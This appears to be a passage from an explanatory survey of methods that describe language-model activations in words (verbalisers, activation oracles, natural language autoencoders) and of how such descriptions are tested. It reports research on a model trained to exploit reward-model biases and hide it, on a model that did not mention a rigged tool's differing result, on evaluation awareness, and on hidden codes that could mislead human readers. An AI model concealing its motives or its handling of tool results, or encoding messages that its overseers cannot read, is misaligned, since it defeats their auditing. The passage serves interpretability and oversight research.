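A question can also suggest its own answer. If we ask whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible reply without finding anything in the vector. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked their own oracles about a request to bypass electronic locks, one invented the explanation that the code "C4YOURSELF" was easy to remember as a brand name. They found such inventions harder to recognise than those in open-ended descriptions, because the oracle builds them around the question.

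The oracles' scores also depend on how a question is worded. "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" are meant to test for the same thing, but rewording of this kind changed the scores by about 10% in either direction. These oracles were trained with only a simple recipe, which probably made both problems worse. An NLA uses the same prompt for every vector, so the user's wording can't affect its descriptions.

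NLAs take much more computation. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, not counting the warm start. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every position in a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer conversations. An oracle can answer a yes/no question in a token or two, though each new question needs another run. Anthropic has trained NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, which anyone can try on the website Neuronpedia.

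Researchers can also turn a verbaliser into an oracle by training it further on questions and answers. In tests on Opus 4.6, this worked better than starting from the ordinary model. But models that had first learned to reproduce the text before a vector often did about as well and took less compute to train. On one test, some of those trained on the most text ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text instead.

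For a yes/no property known in advance, Chalnev recommends training a probe instead of reading a description. The probes scored higher on all six properties in that comparison.

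## How can a description of a vector in words be checked?

Nobody knows the true content of an activation vector, so researchers have to check descriptions of it indirectly. For example, they can compare a description with the text the model was reading, or plant a fact in a model and see whether the description mentions it. Current descriptions usually get the theme of a text right but include many made-up details. Researchers have much less evidence on whether the descriptions' claims about a model's plans and beliefs are true.

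### Claims with and without an answer key

Suppose a verbaliser writes this about the vector at the last word of "John wants his bank to cash the":

> A man wants his bank to cash something. His surname is Smith. The model is about to write "cheque" and suspects that the cheque is forged.

We can compare the first two sentences with the text, which shows that the first is true and the second is invented. We can check the prediction of "cheque" by letting the model continue the text. But the model may never write anything about forgery, so we can't check that claim against either the text or the output. Verbalisers would be most valuable for such claims, because there are easier ways to find out the rest.

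A claim can also be right by luck. A verbaliser trained on English could guess "cheque" from "bank" and "cash" without reading it from the vector, and the description would look the same. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately and requires it to be both true of the vector and grounded in it.

Fluent writing makes a description harder to check, because people tend to believe coherent explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares descriptions of vectors with a psychology experiment from 2005. Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. These explanations were worded much like genuine ones. The researchers could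 tell the explanations were wrong only because the original choice had been recorded, and there is no such record for a vector.

### Answering without the vector

A verbaliser can seem to read a vector when it is only using information it has about the text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this on six sets of questions from earlier studies, including one on countries' currencies and another on athletes' sports. They compared two verbalisers with an ordinary copy of the same model that received the original text and the question but no vectors.

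| Method | What it received | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser trained with LatentQA | Vectors at all positions | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One vector | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The numbers are the average share of correct answers. This means these questions can't show that the verbalisers used anything besides information about the text, though they may have. Control tasks address a similar problem for probes.

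Li and colleagues then checked whether a verbaliser could recover the text from the vectors. They trained a copy of Llama 3 on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its vectors at layer 15. An ordinary Llama 3 then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. It averaged 0.64, the same as the trained verbaliser. So a verbaliser could score this well by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge, without learning anything about how the target model processed it.

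With a single vector, reconstruction was less accurate, and the best version of this method averaged about 0.31. Patchscopes scored 0.38 when a correct answer at any layer counted, but averaged about 0.10 when the vector could be inserted at only one layer.

### Knowledge that only one model has

Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people so they could separate the target model's knowledge from the verbaliser's. They asked verbalisers about six facts, such as each person's country and favourite food.

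In one version, the facts about each person fitted the background their name suggests, and the trained verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new target model on them, the verbaliser was right 3% of the time. It had apparently been guessing the country from the name. In a third version, both the names and the facts were made up, and neither verbaliser gave any correct answers.

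The researchers then made a larger set of such people, with at most ten possible answers to each question, and trained the verbalisers on it too. In the last test, only the verbalisers had this training.

| Who had learned about the people | Trained verbaliser | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target model only (smaller set) | 0 | 0 |
| Both models | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbaliser only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

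The verbalisers did just as well when the target model contained no information about these people, so their answers can't be evidence of what it contained. Li and colleagues say a faithful verbaliser should have scored 0 in the last test. That is slightly too strict, because a verbaliser that read nothing from the vectors would still average 10% by guessing among ten answers.

The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret. The target model had learned the facts, but its vectors may not have contained them at the positions tested. On the larger set, even a probe trained on the target model's vectors averaged only 0.25.

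These tests used models with eight billion parameters and didn't include natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, which had more varied training, did recover some facts that only the target model had learned. So verbalisers can sometimes recover such facts from the target model's vectors, but a correct answer is good evidence of this only if the verbaliser couldn't have produced it without them.

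### True themes and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs at Anthropic, measured how often the descriptions contain false claims about the text. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims and compare them with the text. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting known properties.

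Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage on Korean history, the description correctly mentioned records of the Joseon dynasty, but it also named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that wasn't in the passage. Most false claims were related to the text in this way, which makes them harder to notice.

Repetition is another sign that a claim is true. The researchers described the vectors at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final token's description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in descriptions from earlier positions. But neighbouring vectors share much of their content, so a verbaliser could repeat the same wrong guess.

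They also tried using the reconstructor to check individual claims, by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the rebuilt vector became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results varied so much between texts that the method is only a weak test of any single claim.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details became more common during standard NLA training, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no such increase. The two studies used different models and measures, so both results could be right.

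Chen thinks part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to output a single vector. For example, suppose one description fits the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, while another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best single guess for either description is the average, (0, 0). If the real vector is (1, 0), both descriptions have a squared error of 1 and get the same reward, although only the first fits. Chen's method, Flow-NLA, models the range of vectors that a description could fit, so it can reward the first description more. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it limited the growth of unsupported details, and the descriptions were as useful as those from standard training.

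### Looking for a hidden code

The verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code that would mislead human readers, such as using "purple" to mean a poem about a rabbit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by rewriting descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. A code that depended on the word "purple", for example, should break when the description is translated into French. But paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points each reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Summarising them in two or three sentences reduced it much more, but a summary also leaves out ordinary information.

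These results are good evidence against a code based on particular words, but they don't rule out false statements that keep their meaning in translation. If both models used "a poem about a mouse" to mean a poem about a rabbit, the French translation would work as well as the English.

An experiment by Zhang and Turner suggests that training wouldn't correct this. Zhang and Turner trained two natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for the same Qwen model, one starting from ordinary descriptions and the other from implausible ones, as Denamganaï (2026) describes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. By the end of training, the two NLAs rebuilt vectors almost equally well, explaining 70% and 68% of the variance. A language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, compared with 0.7% of the second's. Nobody has checked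 how reliable these judgements are, and the low figures suggest a strict judge. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that descriptions can be much less plausible and still be almost as useful for rebuilding vectors.

### An audit with a planted motive

Researchers can give a model a hidden motive, so that they know the right answer, and then ask an auditor to find the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained for this purpose. Its training data included documents about a fake Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the automated graders used in training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

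The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the target model and, depending on the test, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a search of the training data. The auditor succeeded only if it discovered that the target model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models, so finding the chocolate habit alone didn't count.

According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. Both the NLA and the SAE were trained only on general data, which did not include vectors from the fake documents.

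This is some of the best evidence that NLAs are useful, because the researchers knew the right answer. But auditors failed at least 85% of the time, and they didn't find significantly more odd habits with NLAs than without them. When auditors could search the early training data, they often found the fake documents in it almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help.

The comparison with the SAE also isn't quite equal, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the target model and had therefore already learned about the fake study. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it could have been reporting its own knowledge. An auditor might not mind, since the target model has the same knowledge, but the result doesn't prove that the motive was encoded in the vectors. However, NLAs trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned specific biases but never reward models, which suggests that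 the vectors did matter.

### Does the model believe it is being tested?

Models in ordinary use have no planted answer to compare a description with, so researchers can only change the circumstances and check whether the descriptions change as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for claims that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. They described the vectors at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted a transcript if any of its descriptions mentioned a test.

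Anthropic reports that this happened in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding and on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered the model towards a direction associated with being tested.

Šekrst and Geld object that these results don't identify the state as a belief. A vector that encoded only that a prompt looked artificial, or was formatted like a benchmark, would probably respond to the same changes. The results do show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but "the model believes it is being tested" is only one possible interpretation of it.

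The percentages are also poor estimates of how often the model believes it is being tested. On a blackmail test, the model's own writing mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did, probably because the 50 sampled tokens missed the relevant passages.

### Why an accurate rebuild doesn't prove a description true

A description needs to distinguish a vector from others, but it can do this while being wrong about what the vector does in the model. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the vector from the list of words alone. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be missing or false without affecting the result.

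One study examined how Claude Haiku 3.5 names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers suspected that the model first identifies Texas and then answers "Austin". When they replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Their explanation predicted this change, so the experiment could have proved the explanation wrong. Rebuilding a vector, by contrast, doesn't test any prediction about what the model will do.

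The argument shows that reconstruction alone can't establish a vector's role, but not that reconstruction is unrelated to truth. If a vector encodes an intention to soften bad news, mentioning that intention could help the reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the score rewards only movement towards the right vector, so a false explanation with a similar effect would score just as well. Researchers can measure how often a false claim scores as well as a true one.

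### One false claim in an otherwise identical description

Denamganaï measured this in an October 2026 draft, using a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turns each of two descriptions into a vector, and the two vectors are compared to see which has the higher cosine similarity to the original.

The easier version compared the correct description for each of 40 conversations with eight descriptions of vectors from other conversations. The correct description won all 320 comparisons.

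In the harder version, another model rewrote the description so that one claim became false. For example, it changed a description of a conversation about trademark compliance to mention copyright, and left every other word the same. The original beat the false version only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points across 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result could be no better than guessing. The false versions also worked about as well as the originals for picking out the right vector from 40 candidates, with success rates of 94.9% and 95.0% respectively.

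This happens because the vector rebuilt from the original description is already about 22 degrees away from the true one, and changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, mostly at right angles to the existing error. By the rule for right-angled triangles on a sphere, the cosine of the new error is cos 22° × cos 1.6° ≈ 0.9268. The new error is about 22.06 degrees, so the false claim adds only about 0.06 degrees.

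| Change to the description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One false claim | 0.06° |
| One word swapped without regard to meaning | 0.05° |
| Light paraphrase that keeps all claims | 1.78° |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86° |

A true description in different words therefore did more damage than a false one in nearly the same words. Paraphrasing still did little damage compared with substituting another conversation's description. The median rewrite by another model did 2.1% as much damage as that substitution, which agrees with Anthropic's evidence against a hidden code. However, 5% of the rewrites did more than a quarter as much, for no reason visible in the text.

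The experiment covers one NLA for one small model, and its 60.2% may underestimate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true, although NLAs often invent details. If half of the claims were already false before they were altered, we would expect the original descriptions to win 50% of the comparisons for those claims. They would then have to win about 70% of the comparisons for the true claims to reach 60.2% overall.

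Denamganaï also describes the result as an upper bound on what a human could learn from the descriptions, because the test uses the true vector and the reconstructor trained with the verbaliser. But cosine similarity may miss information that the rebuilt vector contains. In another test, a small probe trained on the reconstructor's output scored 0.903 at telling original descriptions from reworded ones, while cosine similarity scored 0.533. Nobody has yet reported whether such a probe can detect false claims.

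All the false claims were about the conversation, so anyone with the transcript could have spotted them. The experiment doesn't test claims about what the model plans or believes. The reconstructor might do better on such claims if the vector encodes plans more strongly than small details, but it might also do worse.

### Edits, other methods and hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a model's output by editing an NLA's description, for example from "reward" to "penalty". These experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model, but they are weaker evidence that the original description was right. Šekrst and Geld note that the model may have responded to the new direction as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised.

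Agreement with an independent method is better evidence, but only for the claims the other method can test. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its vectors suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate analysis of SAE features found that it had computed a number ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this outweighed the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception at the point where the model gave its answer. The feature analysis supports the account of the calculation, but it doesn't show whether the model represented its answer as deceptive.

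Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and then testing these in other ways. This worked well when descriptions mentioned Russian and the researchers went on to find faulty training data. Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice fails where it matters most, because nobody has known correct answers against which to check claims about hidden aims or strategic deception in a real model. Such claims are indeed hard to confirm, but researchers can still use a hypothesis about a hidden aim to predict what a model will do in a new situation, and test that prediction without observing the aim directly.

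Šekrst and Geld suggest a way to make such tests easier to run. Researchers would change one explanatory claim in a description and see whether the rebuilt vector changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and researchers should mark it as unverified. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two rebuilt vectors and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also want reports to separate claims that identify a vector from claims about its role, and to include the rate of false claims about the text. An auditor should need stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

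Denamganaï proposes a test whose answer can't be worked out from the text. Researchers would run a model twice on the same transcript and steer it towards a different attitude each time. Someone with only the transcript would have to guess which run was which, so a verbaliser that did better than chance would have to be using the vectors. The researchers would still need to confirm from the model's later behaviour that the steering had produced the intended attitudes.
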